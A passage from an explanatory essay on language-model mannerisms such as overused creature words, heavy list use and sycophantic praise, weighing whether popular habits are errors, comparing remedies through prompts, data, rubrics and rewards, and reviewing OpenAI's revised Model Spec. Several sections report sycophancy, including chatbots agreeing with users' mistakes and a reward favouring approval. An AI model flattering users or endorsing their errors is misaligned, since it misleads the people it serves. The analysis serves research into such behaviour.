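Banning the sign may only lead the model to another. OpenAI found several other overused creatures alongside the goblins in its training data. A ban can also be too broad, because some users deserve praise and some explanations need a list. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) handles this by separating two questions. A language model labels the kind of praise an answer contains and is told not to consider whether the praise is justified. Annotators follow separate instructions to decide whether it is excessive. A rubric that covered both questions could penalise empty compliments without discouraging an assistant from telling a student that a proof is correct.

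### Is a popular habit an error?

These count as failures only if the developer doesn't want the habit, which is open to dispute when most raters like it. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the structured version of an answer about nine times in ten. On one view, an assistant that writes many lists is giving people what they want, and critics who object are trying to impose a minority taste on a product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that is built for its users.

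One objection is that raters judge answers one at a time, while users encounter a habit repeatedly over months. OpenAI says of its own case that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming. Suppose a reader gets one unit of pleasure from the first goblin and 0.1 less from each one after it. The eleventh gives no pleasure, later ones are annoying, and after 21 the reader has gained nothing overall. If each rater sees only one goblin, they would all record a full unit of pleasure. Preference data could then unanimously favour a habit that leaves regular users worse off.

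The numbers are invented. The evidence for this effect varies by habit. The effect fits the complaints about goblins and Sam Altman's remark about too many em dashes, but it fits flattery less well. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people continued to rate conversations with an affirming chatbot as more helpful. Nobody seems to have tested whether people tire of lists. Researchers could randomly assign people an assistant that uses many lists or one that uses few, and ask them after a month whether they want to switch.

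Another objection is that a majority's taste overrides everyone else's. An assistant trained on Community Alignment would tend to write lists even for the 18 percent of raters who, by Movva and colleagues' estimate, prefer paragraphs. *Inverse Constitutional AI* also found opposite tastes among PRISM's participants. The principles recovered from one group of people born in the same region favoured concise answers, while those from another group often favoured more detail. These results are tentative because they rest on 30 choices from the first group and 80 from the second, with no separate pairs for testing.

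Each choice also records only which answer a person preferred, not how strongly. If four people slightly prefer a list and a fifth finds it unreadable, the data shows four votes to one. A developer who cares about how much people benefit, and not only how many, needs to measure strength of preference too.

Defenders of the majority's taste can reply that any default will disappoint somebody and that users can ask for a different style. This is a reasonable defence of lists if the assistant reliably follows such requests and people know they can make them. It is weaker for habits people don't notice, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. Half of the beginners in the study by Bo and colleagues noticed no difference between a chatbot that did this and one that corrected them, so they would have had no reason to ask for a change.

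Whether a popular habit is an error therefore depends partly on what the developer was trying to achieve. In its current Spec, OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*) and tells the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or after more thought. By that standard, a habit isn't justified just because it wins most comparisons.

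### What each remedy leaves in place

Developers can try to remove a habit by changing the system prompt, the training data, the rubric or the reward. The table shows what remains after each change.

| Change | Example | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Telling Codex not to mention creatures | The trained habit, which can return if someone removes the instruction |
| Training data | Filtering out examples with creature words | Any reward that favours the habit, and whatever the model learned in pretraining |
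| Rubric | Adding a rule against opening compliments | The judge's own tastes and errors, and habits that the rule doesn't name |
| Reward | Removing the reward for the Nerdy personality | The habit in models already trained, and in the answers they have written |

A system prompt is the quickest remedy. OpenAI used one to limit GPT-4o's sycophancy until it could restore the earlier model. A prompt is also easy to change for each user, so it suits disagreements about taste. It is less suitable for sycophancy, because users may not know they need the instruction.

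Removing a reward may not make an existing habit less common. In the amplification formula, a bonus of zero leaves the odds of the habit unchanged. If training has raised a habit from 20 to 65 percent of answers and the developer continues from that model without the bonus, the formula predicts that the habit will stay at 65 percent. Bringing it back to 20 percent would take a penalty as large as the original bonus. The developer could instead restart from an earlier checkpoint, provided that its SFT data doesn't already contain the habit.

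Changing only the data has the opposite weakness. If a developer filters goblins out of the SFT examples but keeps a reward that favours them, RL can make them common again from a very low starting rate. OpenAI therefore had good reason to change both the data and the reward for its later models.

Adding a rule to the rubric is the best fix for a habit the rubric overlooked. It does little if the developer has already forbidden the habit but another reward still favours it. In that case, the developer has to change that reward or its weight.

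### OpenAI drops most of its style guidance

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec contained a good deal of advice on style. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the sections "Be approachable", which set a warm and empathetic default, and "Use appropriate style", which covered formatting, including bullet points.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired most of the detailed style guidance. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), style should now adapt to what people prefer. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it reorganised the Spec because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

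Shorter guidance might reduce one cause of mannerisms. If a specification mentions bullet points or warmth, an AI judge that uses it may reward any answer with bullet points or warm phrases. A specification that asks only for a style that suits the reader gives the judge no such features to look for, but it is also harder to test. Developers can check a rule against opening compliments by counting them, but to check whether a style suits the reader, someone has to decide what each reader wanted.

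An explicit request for prose is clear evidence of what a user prefers, but thumbs-up clicks from all users mostly show what is popular with the people who click. A model that learned from those clicks could keep giving everyone the majority's style even if its specification told it to adapt. Removing the guidance also doesn't fix a reward that contradicts the specification, which was the problem in April 2025.

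The revised Spec treats opinions differently from style. Users can ask the model to argue for a particular view, but otherwise it should approach questions objectively. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people respond more to whether a chatbot takes their side than to how friendly it sounds. Some habits are hard to classify as either opinion or style. For example, "Your feelings are valid" is a stock phrase, but it can also endorse a mistaken belief.

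Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI removed guidance about character as well as style, because the old Spec had sections telling the model to love humanity and to be curious. If a model's way of writing follows from the kind of character it has learned to play, as Marks and colleagues suggest, removing such guidance could change its style in unintended ways. Anthropic relies more on describing a character. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them, and says that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour.

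Neither company has shown that its approach produces fewer mannerisms. Anthropic says Claude's answers might not always match its constitution, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. OpenAI is exploring new training methods to teach the five values and plans to share results later. Independent advice on writing these documents is also scarce, which is partly why Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) offer guidance in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*. They also list eight open problems.

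Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the revised Spec is that many of its examples have answers that several principles already support. Such examples can't teach a model what to do when the principles conflict. For style, a harder example would be a user who has always liked long, formatted answers and now asks a question that needs one sentence.
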